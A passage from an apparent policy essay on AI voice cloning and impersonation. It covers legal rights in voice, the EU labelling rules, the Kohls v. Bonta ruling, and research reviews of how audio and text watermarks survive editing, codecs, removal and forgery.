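One objection is that this distinction protects the model's honesty more than it protects the victim. A fraudster can ask for a draft and paste it into a message, deceiving the recipient just as much as if the chatbot had sent it. Defenders can answer that a human chose to send the message and can be held responsible, and that refusing all drafts would mostly burden honest users. This answer is reasonable for text, which deceives only if someone presents it as genuine. It is weaker for cloned voices,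 because anyone who overhears a good clone will take it as the person speaking. That is a reason for stricter rules on voices than on text.

The person's authorisation matters as well as honesty. If a minister has approved an AI agent to answer routine letters in the first person, the agent makes claims to third parties on the minister's authority. The remaining question is whether correspondents should know that a machine wrote the reply, which is a matter for disclosure rules.

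Some instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec* lead to a similar division. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline and offer help with the claim instead, because the user has revealed a plan to forge someone's approval. If the user's purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should usually assume good intentions and comply. It should not decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intent.

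On those principles, a model would probably write a first-person article in the transport minister's name if the user gave no sign of a dishonest purpose. If the user then published it as the minister's own work, the user would break OpenAI's usage policy. The restriction on impersonation falls mainly on the person who passes the words off as someone else's, which is consistent with the argument about assertion. The drawback is that a model following these instructions cannot apply a strict consent rule to text, because it has no equivalent of a voice sample to check and must rely mostly on what the user volunteers.

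A rule that AI tools must refuse to play real people would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, because nobody seems to have asked the tool in his case to imitate him.

### Rights in a voice and a likeness

A company's rules bind only its own customers, and it can change them whenever it likes. Some courts and legislatures have begun to give people who are imitated a legal right, which usually depends on whether they consented.

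In about the last week of September 2026, a Japanese court gave legal protection to the human voice for the first time, Zampano reports. A popular anime voice actor had demanded that TikTok close an account using an AI clone of his baritone without permission. A distinctive voice is an actor's livelihood, so the case favoured recognising such a right. A politician, or someone whose voice has no commercial value, might not succeed as easily.

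Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, has filed a trademark application with the European Union's Intellectual Property Office that includes a four-second recording of her saying "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" ("I am Giorgia Meloni"). The actor Matthew McConaughey had earlier registered trademarks to secure rights to clips of his voice. Italian media reported that a trademark would not automatically stop AI imitations of Meloni but could give her another legal tool against them.

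Trademarks are poorly suited to attributed speech. They identify for customers the source of goods or services, so the registration would be most useful against someone who used a similar recording to sell something. A clone of Meloni announcing a tax rise would not advertise a product, and it would not have to contain the registered phrase.

In the United States, the right of publicity protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026) reports that states are adding civil and criminal liability for AI content that replicates a person's identity, alongside separate laws on imitating election candidates. It recommends that companies consider limits on what their AI systems accept and produce, and stricter rules for users. Such liability gives a provider a financial reason to refuse doubtful requests, even where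 no law requires refusal.

Rights based on voice and likeness protect people less when someone invents written words for them. The lobby group's fuel-tax article does not copy the minister's voice or face. It uses the minister's name, but a court might not regard a political article as commercial use. The minister would then have to rely on older law, such as defamation, and show that the false statement had damaged their reputation.

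## The case against compulsory labels

Opponents of compulsory labels want the law to punish people who defraud, defame or impersonate others, whatever tools they use, and to let everyone else use synthetic speech without announcing it. The minister in the fuel-tax example would have to sue. They believe that deepfakes have done less harm than legislators feared, and that the duty to mark and label falls mainly on people who weren't deceiving anyone. In the United States, they also argue that the government may not force satirists to add its wording to their jokes.

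Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the EU legislated against a threat "that never really materialized". He accepts that deepfakes could still become a serious problem, but thinks people have correctly identified most AI-altered content so far. In his view, a more common abuse is for people caught behaving badly on genuine video to claim it is a deepfake, usually without success.

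### How much harm there has been

Masnick gives no figure for the share of fakes that people have caught. Such a figure would be hard to produce because fakes that nobody exposes are never counted. The available evidence consists of individual incidents, fraud totals that combine many methods, and estimates from companies that sell protection.

New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls imitating Joe Biden's voice were made in January 2024. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages while posing as senior US officials. That July, a State Department cable described an impostor who had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers. A US official said the attempts had failed. Nobody knows how many other cases went unnoticed.

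Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That total includes scams that used no AI, so it does not show how much people lost to scams that used cloned voices. It also excludes losses that victims never reported.

Vendors' estimates deserve the most caution. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* repeated an estimate from the security company Doppel that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues correctly identified about 61% of clones. The two figures may not conflict, since 61% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and arguably doesn't amount to recognising clones reliably. But neither figure measures how often people encounter a clone or lose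 anything because of one.

Campaigns used synthetic speech in the 2026 American elections, but the evidence from those elections does not show that it changed results. The Talarico video came from a national party committee that put its name and an AI label on it. Neither that case nor the Biden case shows how many votes synthetic speech changed, if any.

Still, people do mistake political fakes for real recordings. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the main American court case on the subject, Judge Mendez (2025) found that ordinary people had mistaken some satirical AI videos for real ones. The judge also accepted expert evidence that political deepfakes can influence voters or confuse them into not voting.

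Masnick's argument is therefore stronger for elections than for fraud. Many people see a public video and any of them may expose it, while only one person hears a cloned voice on the telephone and may send money before anyone else learns of the call. Even a very large amount of fraud would do little to justify compulsory labels, because fraudsters would not add them. It would better justify watermarks, which the generating company adds whatever the user intends.

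### Marks as grounds for accusation

Masnick is concerned for people who use AI reasonably and will face accusations from a large group hostile to any use of it. He has no sympathy for people who dislike watermarks because they can no longer cheat. He uses AI to review and edit his own articles but not to write them. He points to a rating scheme with five levels of AI involvement, which a watermark test reduces to a yes or no.

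Opponents can use a watermark to discredit a person's statement even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a councillor drafts a statement, asks Claude to reorganise it, and approves every line. An opponent who detected the watermark could claim that a machine had written the councillor's views.

*The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) treats detection as many separate challenges, including disinformation, scams and content moderation, though it credits the EU code with sensible answers to several questions. A platform looking for a fake speech needs to know whose voice it contains, and a general test for AI won't reveal that.

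Masnick exaggerates when he writes that hostile readers have "been handed a detector". In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson welcomed the law but was "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools. Because Anthropic restricts its text detector to selected organisations, casual accusers cannot use it on the councillor's statement.

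Part of the problem comes from how companies comply. Masnick notes in his Techdirt article that the EU code does not require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, but Anthropic watermarks it. He concedes that such text would be hard to separate from fully generated text. He is less convinced that Anthropic had to apply the watermark worldwide, since websites often restrict features by country. However, a company can usually tell where a user is without knowing where the text will end up, and someone in Ohio can write a statement that thousands of people in France read.

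### What honest speakers have to do

The EU rules apply even when nobody intends to deceive, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig stressed when the European Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. The table shows how the rules apply to several honest uses.

| Use | Machine-readable mark | Notice to the audience |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster dubs an interview in a clone of the guest's voice | The provider adds one | Required if listeners would think the guest had spoken those words |
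| A patient talks to family through a banked voice | The provider adds one | Not required |
| The same patient gives a lecture at work | The provider adds one | Depends on whether the audience would be misled |
| An office publishes Claude's translation of a minister's speech | Claude adds one | Not required after a proper human review, if someone takes editorial responsibility |
| A columnist asks Claude to correct punctuation | Often too faint to detect | Not required after a proper human review, if someone takes editorial responsibility |

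The burden on the broadcaster is small. A sentence before the interview takes a few seconds and helps listeners, because a translator, not the guest, chose the English words. It also helps the guest if a phrase later proves controversial.

The patient has a stronger complaint, because a spoken notice at every meeting would draw attention to the illness each time, even though the words are the patient's own. But the EU test depends on what the audience would believe, and colleagues who know about the device are not misled. For a lecture to strangers, a line in the programme could inform the audience without interrupting the speaker. A law that required spoken notices at fixed intervals, whatever the audience knew, would be much harder to defend.

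For written speech, the burden is paperwork. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg warn that publishers who use the EU exception for reviewed text would struggle to rely on an informal or undocumented review if a regulator asked about it. A large newspaper already keeps such records, but someone who writes a local newsletter alone probably doesn't, and may find it easier to add a label that makes the work look more automated than it was.

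Another objection is that compulsory marking could expose anonymous speakers. American law has long protected them, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A notice reading only "AI-made voice" names no one, so it threatens anonymity much less than that ban did. Tracing is the greater risk. If a company can link a watermarked clip to a customer's account, as ElevenLabs can, a government might demand the name of someone who used a cloned voice to mock its leader. Legislators could keep the mark but reduce that risk by requiring a court order before a company discloses who made a clip.

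### *Kohls v. Bonta* and compelled speech

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris with the word "PARODY" in its title. It used a clone of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video in a post viewed more than 100 million times, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

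| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | People and organisations that distribute election messages | Large online platforms |
| Main duty | Not to spread, knowingly and with malice, realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election | To remove or label such posts, and let Californians report them |
| Treatment of satire | Allowed only with a label | In dispute |
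| Ruling in August 2025 | Unconstitutional | Overridden by federal law on online platforms |

AB 2839 applied for 120 days before an election and, for some content, 60 days after it. Anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue the person who distributed it. Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that people who reposted a fake also risked a lawsuit.

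The judge, John Mendez, first considered how closely the court had to examine the law. AB 2839 covered speech on particular subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and it set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters than for other speakers. Under the First Amendment, a law that draws such distinctions must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling reason for it and use the least restrictive means available.

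California compared AB 2839 to laws on defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Judge Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", whereas fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered an injury. Defamation law also allows only people harmed by the statement to sue. EPIC, a privacy group, supported the state in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) but conceded, as Mendez pointed out, that AB 2839 went further than laws against impersonating officials or misusing a person's likeness.

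The judge accepted that California had a compelling reason to protect its elections, and cited the Biden calls as an example of the danger. The law failed because the state had narrower options. It could have prohibited only false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only candidates harmed by a fake to sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers. California's expert testified that fakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract, but the plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowdsourced notes on social media, and the judge held that the state had not shown such methods would fail.

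The label required on satire had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. On Kohls' video, it would have filled the entire frame. The judge concluded that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also held that a law forcing people to add even a factual statement to non-commercial speech has to pass strict scrutiny, so the label could not be upheld just because it was accurate.

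California offered to drop the size requirement. Mendez replied that the remaining rule would label satire but leave deliberately deceptive fakes unlabelled. This reasoning leaves some room for a different law. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) had suggested that sufficiently narrow labelling rules might survive. Requiring a small notice on every realistic election fake would avoid the problems of size and of singling out comedians, though a court would still apply strict scrutiny.

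Spoken labels show how hard it is to set an acceptable burden. In the 2024 order, the court considered it reasonable to require a disclosure at the start and end of audio and every two minutes in between, and left that rule in force. The same judge struck it down in 2025 because it was part of a section about candidates who depict themselves and so applied only to certain speakers. Three-second notices on the 2024 schedule would take up 3% of a ten-minute recording (18 seconds) but 20% of a 30-second message (six seconds). The 2025 ruling cites an earlier decision that a warning covering 20% of an advertisement was unjustified or unduly burdensome.

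The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, places such videos in a tradition of exaggerated political speech that includes the American Founders. The comparison works for exaggeration but less well for imitation, because readers of a hostile pamphlet or cartoon know that the politician did not produce it, while listeners to a cloned voice may not. The title of Kohls' video made the joke clear to people who saw it, but anyone can copy a video without its title.

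European legislators let makers of evident satire put the notice where it does not spoil the work. This would keep the notice from blocking the screen, but it would not satisfy someone who objects in principle to any state-required notice. The EU also does not have to meet the First Amendment's standards.

### Where the American cases stand

The injunction against AB 2839 protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement. The continuing appeal concerns AB 2655, the law for platforms. Mendez held that AB 2655 is overridden by Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the court did not decide whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment.

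The plaintiffs argue in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) that the law would require platforms to use "state-of-the-art" techniques to find deceptive posts about candidates and officials nationwide, and would encourage them to remove lawful speech as a precaution. The free-speech group FIRE and TechFreedom support the plaintiffs in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), and the Liberty Justice Center (2026) argues that replying to false speech remains an effective remedy.

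California filed its opening brief in January 2026 and the plaintiffs answered in March, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page maintained by Kohls' lawyers. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December. Kohls and a Minnesota legislator have also challenged that state's law on election deepfakes.

A district court refused to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Requiring a company to describe its product may be easier to defend than requiring a comedian to label a parody. If so, American legislators would have more freedom to make AI providers mark their output than to make speakers label it.

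### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules can point to many existing ones. Mendez mentions privacy, copyright and defamation claims. Barnes & Thornburg add that American law on deceptive business practices applies to AI content as it does to any other, and that an FTC rule against fake reviews carries penalties of up to roughly $50,000 per violation. These laws apply equally to a cloned voice, a human impressionist and an invented quotation, and they require no action from the honest broadcaster or the patient.

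The Biden calls tested this approach, with mixed results. Besides Kramer's $6 million fine, Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. A law written for cloned voices could close gaps of that kind without requiring labels from anyone. Several states now have laws on election impersonation or AI in political messages, including New Hampshire, New York and New Jersey, according to *Is This Real?*

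Existing law is weakest against organised fraud. Romero-Moreno argues in *The enforced technical mandate* that financial deepfake fraud has outpaced the rules, partly because criminals now sell it as a service. A victim can sue only someone they can find, and a caller in another country who uses a stolen voice may never be identified.

The best argument against relying on existing law alone is timing. The Biden calls went out two days before the primary, and the verdict came almost 17 months later. A fine may deter the next consultant, but it could not have helped voters know that weekend whether the president was really speaking. A label could have helped them only if Kramer had obeyed a labelling law.

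## Whether watermarks survive and can be trusted

A watermark on the Biden calls would not have depended on Kramer's honesty, but it would have helped voters only if it had survived the telephone network and whatever they used to record the call. Kramer might also have tried to remove it. And if outsiders can forge a watermark, a speaker's opponent could add one to a genuine recording and present the real words as synthetic.

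Measure 3.3 of the European Commission's code of practice requires signatories to keep their marks detectable after typical processing, as far as is technically feasible, and to assess how well the marks withstand malicious attacks.

| Kind of change in the code | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in place | Noise, filtering, recompression, voice enhancement | Replacing words |
| Changes to timing or position | Cropping, pitch shifting, time stretching | Inserting or deleting characters, paraphrase, translation |
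| Leaving the digital world | Playback and re-recording | Printing and scanning |
| Malicious attacks | Copying, removing, regenerating or modifying the mark | The same |

The code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories report results from their own tests and may choose whether to involve independent experts. They can also count all their marking methods together, so signed metadata may make up for a weak watermark in the reported results, even though platforms often remove that metadata.

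### Ordinary handling of sound

Early audio watermarks worked well until the audio went through a kind of processing they had not been trained to withstand. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested three systems, AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark, each on 20,000 short clips in 25 languages. Without further processing, every system's miss rate and false-positive rate were below 1%. Filtering, echo and tempo changes did little damage to the watermarks. But neural codecs, which learn to compress speech into a compact code and rebuild it, caused very high miss rates while leaving the speech clear.

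One conventional format for internet audio did similar damage in that benchmark. But *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that AudioSeal and WavMark survived the same format every time, so the result probably depends on how strongly the software compresses the sound. Liu and colleagues also found that after some changes to the audio, the rate of missed watermarks differed between men's and women's voices and between languages. This is a reason to be cautious about later work, much of which used only English audiobook recordings.

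In a broader test called RAW-Bench, Sony researchers tested four watermarking systems against 20 kinds of change to the audio (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*). Five expert listeners helped to separate changes that nobody would notice from those that were audible but acceptable. Averaged over the audible changes, the systems recovered the complete hidden message from 62% to 78% of speech clips.

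Neural codecs were by far the hardest condition. Three of the four systems recovered no complete messages after either of the two codecs tested. AudioSeal recovered 65% to 78% of messages after the first codec, whose architecture it shares, and none after the second. Retraining it on the full set of changes raised recovery after the first codec to between 79% and 90%, but recovery after the second remained at zero.

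Özer and colleagues think watermarking and audio compression fundamentally conflict. A watermark hides information in parts of the audio that people cannot hear, and a codec saves space by discarding those parts. They expect that if both technologies keep improving, codecs will remove the watermarks.

A watermark can sometimes be detected even when the message it carries can no longer be read. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, found that after fairly strong neural compression, AudioSeal's detector still picked up a mark in about 60% of clips but could read the whole message in only 0.1%. Detection is enough for a voter who wants to know whether AI made a call, but an investigator who wants to trace the call to a version of a model needs the message.

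Figures from separate studies are hard to compare. In Sony's test, no AudioSeal messages were readable after one codec, but Brulec and colleagues recovered between 48% and 90% of messages after the same codec. The two teams used different recordings and sampling rates, and perhaps different versions of AudioSeal. All these researchers worked with openly available watermarks, so none of their results apply directly to SynthID, which ElevenLabs and OpenAI use.

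A telephone line carries a narrower range of sound than a studio recording. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) imitated part of this by reducing the sampling rate to 8 kHz, the traditional rate for telephone speech. AudioSeal scored 0.995 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses marks or raises false alarms. This is encouraging for the Biden example, but a real call may also involve compression, lost fragments and noise-suppression software. When Chernin and Fetaya added background noise and removed it with such software, AudioSeal's score fell below 0.1. The code lists voice enhancement among typical processing, and video calls use it routinely.

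A voter with a suspicious voicemail might play it aloud and record it on another device. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine watermarks this way and measured the share of the message's bits that a detector recovered, where guessing gives 50%. When the recording device was close to the loudspeaker, the detector recovered most of the bits from WavMark and Timbre but did about as well as guessing on the others. From across a room, it did badly on nearly all of them. The test used only five clips per watermark, so these results are rough. Juvela instead simulated the echo of real rooms and detected WavMark in every clip and AudioSeal in 82%, but the simulation left out the loudspeaker and the microphone.

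Processing a clip can also make a detector find watermarks that aren't there. Brulec and colleagues set the detector for their own watermark to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked clips. When they added white noise, it wrongly flagged 15%. AudioSeal's detector made no false detections under noise, but it wrongly flagged 7.6% after the most severe neural compression. The false positive rate for a politician's speech recorded in a noisy hall may therefore be much higher than the rate measured on clean studio recordings.

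### Watermarks built for neural codecs

Between July and November 2026, several research groups published watermarks designed to survive neural codecs. A neural codec turns speech into a set of numbers that describe its main features, then rebuilds the sound from them. The most common approach is to make the mark part of those numbers, so that the codec is more likely to keep it along with the speech.

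Brulec and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea with their DeltaMark, which adds the same small change to the numbers for every recording that carries a given message. The codec preserved these learned changes about twice as well as random changes of the same size. Most of the benefit appeared even without training the watermark against codecs, which supports the idea that its location matters.

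Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a 32-bit message in a similar set of numbers and varied how much of the training involved one codec (*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*). Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) spread a 16-bit message over several layers of a codec's description of the speech (*NeuMark*). Chernin and Fetaya kept an older design but trained it on speech that had been through a neural codec. Juvela combined a codec-based generator with training on two very compact codecs.

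The table gives their main results. PESQ is a standard measure of how close processed speech sounds to the original. Clean speech scores about 4.6, and Chernin and Fetaya treat speech that scores above 4 as nearly indistinguishable from the original.

| Design | Result after neural codecs | Existing watermarks in the same test | Sound quality (PESQ) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 97.1% of bits correct, up from 78.8% with less codec training | Not compared | 3.43, down from 3.73 | Near chance under a harsher codec condition |
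| DeltaMark | 89% detected after four passes | AudioSeal 11% | 3.32, against AudioSeal's 4.48 | 7% detected after one unfamiliar codec |
| CRAW | F1 between 0.83 and 0.99 | 0.25 at best | 3.99, against AudioSeal's 4.25 | Extra processing time |
| NeuMark | Average detection score of 0.88, where chance is 0.50 | AudioSeal 0.70 | Below AudioSeal's 4.43 | Chance after one unfamiliar codec |
| Juvela | 63% to 98% detected | AudioSeal 1% to 100% | 4.39, against AudioSeal's 4.34 | 25% detected after room echo |

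These gains are large. In Juvela's tests, AudioSeal was nearly useless after four of the codec conditions, while the new watermark was still detectable in at least 63% of clips under the same conditions. But most of the designs reduce sound quality somewhat, and providers that sell lifelike voices will be reluctant to accept that.

Some of the quality loss comes from the codec. When Brulec and colleagues passed speech through theirs without adding a mark, PESQ fell to 3.89, so a better codec might recover much of the quality. Chernin and Fetaya's PESQ fell from 4.02 to 3.06 when they trained their system to withstand codecs and other changes. Their remedy was to change how the detector combines evidence from different moments and to remove the mark from the parts of the sound where listeners would notice it most. Repeating each bit three times then restored much of the lost robustness. Removing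 parts of the mark adds about 150 milliseconds per clip, which doesn't matter for a podcast but is awkward in a live conversation.

Juvela's listening test is the most reassuring result on quality. Twenty-six people rated watermarked speech against the originals on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −0.09 with a margin of error of 0.30, so they showed no clear preference.

Juvela's watermark did worse than AudioSeal in other tests. It was detectable in 97% of untouched clips, compared with 100% for AudioSeal. After filtering that removed everything above roughly the range of a traditional telephone line, it was detectable in 69% of clips, while AudioSeal was still detectable in all of them. With room echo, the figures were 25% and 82%. Juvela's watermark also holds no message, so it can show only that it is present. AudioSeal might well be the better choice for a robocall recorded from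 a loudspeaker. Repeated processing also remains a problem for Juvela's watermark, with detection falling to 51% after two randomly chosen codecs and 22% after three.

### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove a watermark can choose the change that damages it most, so a watermark that survives well on average across many changes offers little protection. Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarks under 109 conditions, assuming an attacker who didn't know how they worked. Changing the pitch worked against all nine, leaving fewer than 60% of bits correct even when the speech still sounded good.

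Voice conversion, in which software speaks a recording again in a chosen voice, reduced all seven watermarks tested to chance. However, a measure of how closely the speaker's voice matched the original fell from 0.99, in some cases to little more than 0.5, and sound quality usually fell as well. This makes the method less useful for imitating a minister, because the result needs to sound like the minister. That protection may not last. *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) cites a study of five watermarks in which voice conversion erased the marks even when the software reproduced the speaker's own voice.

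Wen and colleagues also reported a result more favourable to marking. In their scenario, a person marks their own genuine recordings before publishing them, and an attacker trains a speech system on those recordings. With Timbre, the cloned speech carried the person's mark almost every time. A politician's office could in principle use such a mark to show that a clone had come from its recordings. The other watermarks did not carry over into the clones, and Timbre also failed when the attacker used a ready-made system that needed only a sample of the voice, as many cloning services do.

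Liu and colleagues found that attackers who could query a detector often enough could remove watermarks without knowing how the detector worked. The EU code generally requires public access to audio detectors but also encourages limits on how often people can query them. Such limits would hardly affect a journalist checking a few clips, though an attacker with many accounts might get round them.

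Wen and colleagues also point out that nobody can repair a clip's watermark after the clip is released. A provider can improve the watermark on future clips, but once a method of removing the old one becomes known, it works on every clip already released with it.

### Text after editing, paraphrase and translation

A text watermark depends on the exact words, so ordinary editing weakens it. According to the headline of Rijo's report on OpenAI's textGrain, detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words changed. A newspaper could easily change that many words when shortening and polishing a statement, without meaning to hide the statement's origin.

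The loss is much greater than a quarter because changing one word can also remove the mark from the words after it. Suppose that each word's score in the earlier illustration depends on the word itself and the four words before it. If an editor changes 100 words scattered through a 400-word statement, a given word still carries the mark only if it and the four words before it are all untouched, which has a probability of 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 24%.

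The expected z-score then falls from 4.0 to about 0.95. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages would catch about 8% of the edited statements, instead of 95%. If the editor had cut the last 100 words and left the rest alone, the z-score would be 3.5 and the detector would catch almost 90%. The position of the edits therefore matters as much as their number. This calculation does not describe textGrain, but it shows that a steep fall like the one Rijo reported is expected with this kind of watermark.

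A thorough paraphrase leaves few sequences of the original words, so little of the watermark survives. If another company's model rewrites the text and adds its own watermark, a detector may still show that AI was involved, but it will point to the wrong company.

A watermark in a translated text can give evidence about the translator's tools but not about where the statement came from, because translation replaces every word. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to invent a statement by an Estonian minister, and a human translator at a foreign newspaper puts it into English. The English version carries no watermark, even though the minister never made the statement, while Claude's translation of a real speech does carry one.

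The EU code lists paraphrase, translation and changes of file format as typical processing. Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes its watermark, so the company would have to rely on the code's allowance for what is technically feasible.

### Forged marks on genuine speech

Removing a watermark helps a forger pass off a voice clone as real. A forger could also add a false watermark to a genuine recording, which could help a politician disown it or an opponent discredit it.

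The evidence suggests that watermarks resist forgery somewhat better than removal. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary processing did not forge a watermark in any of the three systems they tested, and neither did attackers who could only query the detector. Attackers with full access to the watermarking model succeeded. Müller and Debus cite research in which attackers replaced a legitimate mark with a forged one nearly every time. That attack could shift the blame for a clone from one company to another, but it would not make a human recording appear fake.

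Secrecy matters more for preventing false marking than for preventing removal. Anyone can download the software for AudioSeal and several other watermarks and use it to mark a genuine recording as easily as a synthetic one. Detecting one of these watermarks therefore shows only that someone applied it. A company that keeps its marking software and keys private can draw a stronger conclusion from detecting its own watermark, if nobody has stolen or reconstructed them.

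For this reason the code requires signatories to measure whether their detectors can tell when someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. A provider that can trace clips to its users, as ElevenLabs can, would also have reason to suspect forgery if a mark led to no account or to someone who plainly made something else. A member of the public who sees only "watermark detected" would not have that warning.

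### When a detector learns the mark instead of the fake

Müller and Debus found that a watermark can cause software to classify genuine speech as fake, even if the software was not designed to detect watermarks. Developers train detectors of unmarked fakes on large collections of real and synthetic speech so that the software will learn to recognise traces of synthesis. If all the synthetic clips carry a watermark and none of the real ones do, the software can learn to recognise the watermark instead.

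To test this, the researchers trained two identical detectors on the same collection, but for one they added a watermark to every fake clip. On marked fakes and unmarked genuine speech, that detector had an error rate of 0.7%, against 10.7% for the other, with each set to misclassify fake and genuine clips at the same rate. It did worse when the researchers changed which clips carried a mark.

| Test | Detector trained on unmarked fakes | Detector trained on marked fakes |
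|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed when they carry no mark | 37% | 80% |
| Genuine clips called fake when they carry a mark | 0.3% | 58% |

The detector trained on marked fakes was also worse at recognising unmarked fakes from two other collections. Two further detector designs showed the same pattern, so the problem was not specific to one design. The comparison with the other detector rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any watermark makes detection software classify real speech as fake.

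Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector. It flagged 4 of 100 genuine English clips as fake, and 13 of the same clips after they added PerTh, a watermark from Resemble AI. The detector's vendor confirmed that its training data had included a lot of synthetic speech with that watermark. Two other watermarks had smaller effects, and one had none. Nine extra errors are too few to establish an exact rate, but the increase is consistent with the controlled experiment and the vendor's account of its data.

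The commercial detector caught nearly all the fakes whether or not the mark had been removed, so it had evidently learned real traces of synthesis as well as the mark. The harm was to genuine speech. Müller also works for Resemble AI, so he had no obvious commercial reason to single out that company's watermark for criticism.

A simple remedy is to train the detector on equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips, both real and fake, so that the mark no longer indicates whether a clip is fake. When the researchers did this, adding a mark to genuine speech changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on unmarked fakes returned to about the level of the detector trained without watermarked clips.

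Developers will need this remedy more often now that European law requires providers to mark synthetic speech, because any new collection of fakes is likely to contain many marked recordings. Genuine speech can also carry watermarks, such as those that lead listeners to a lost content credential. A badly trained detector might treat these watermarks as a sign of forgery, although in the commercial test the effect depended on the watermark. If developers separated the search for marks from the search for traces of synthesis, and reported the two results separately, users could at least see which evidence led to a verdict. The code already requires signatories to say which kind of evidence a result rests on, where technically possible.

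### What a platform's screen would catch

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 speech clips for watermarks, and 10,000 of them are clones. Half of the clones come from tools that add a watermark. The detector can still read 80% of those watermarks after ordinary handling, and it wrongly reports a watermark in 1 of every 1,000 unmarked clips. These figures are invented, but they are within the range of the better results for audio watermarks.

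| Clips | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 990,000 | 990 |
| Clones from tools that mark | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Clones from other tools | 5,000 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,995 |

About 80% of the flagged clips are clones, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely at a clip, but not to remove it automatically. The flagged clips also include 990 genuine recordings, and some of the clones will be authorised dubs or speech from patients' communication devices.

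Clips that pass the check are hardly any safer than unchecked clips. Of the 995,005 clips without a flag, 5,995 are clones, so the share of clones has fallen only from 1% to 0.6%, a difference no listener would notice. A platform that described these clips as checked for AI would give its users more confidence than the check justifies.

Because genuine clips far outnumber clones, a small rise in the false positive rate greatly reduces the share of flagged clips that are clones. At 1%, the rate that many of the laboratory tests use, the screen would flag almost 14,000 clips, and only 29% would be clones. That share also falls when fewer marks survive. If the detector could read only 11% of the marks, as with AudioSeal after four passes through a neural codec, it would flag 1,545 clips at the original false positive rate, and 36% would be clones.

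In this example, persuading or compelling more companies to mark their output would reduce the share of clones among unflagged clips more than improving the watermark would. If every mark survived, the share would fall only from 0.6% to 0.5%, because half of the clones never had a mark. If every tool added a mark and survival stayed at 80%, the share would fall to 0.2%. However, makers of open-weight models cannot stop users from altering the software so that it no longer adds marks.

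A journalist checking one suspicious clip is in a better position than the platform. Suppose the journalist thinks the clip is equally likely to be genuine or a clone, and that a clone could have come from any of these tools. With the original error rates, a positive result raises the chance of a clone from 50% to 99.7%, assuming nobody has forged the mark. A negative result lowers it only to about 38%, because six in ten clones in this example have no readable mark.

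## Whether a label changes what people believe

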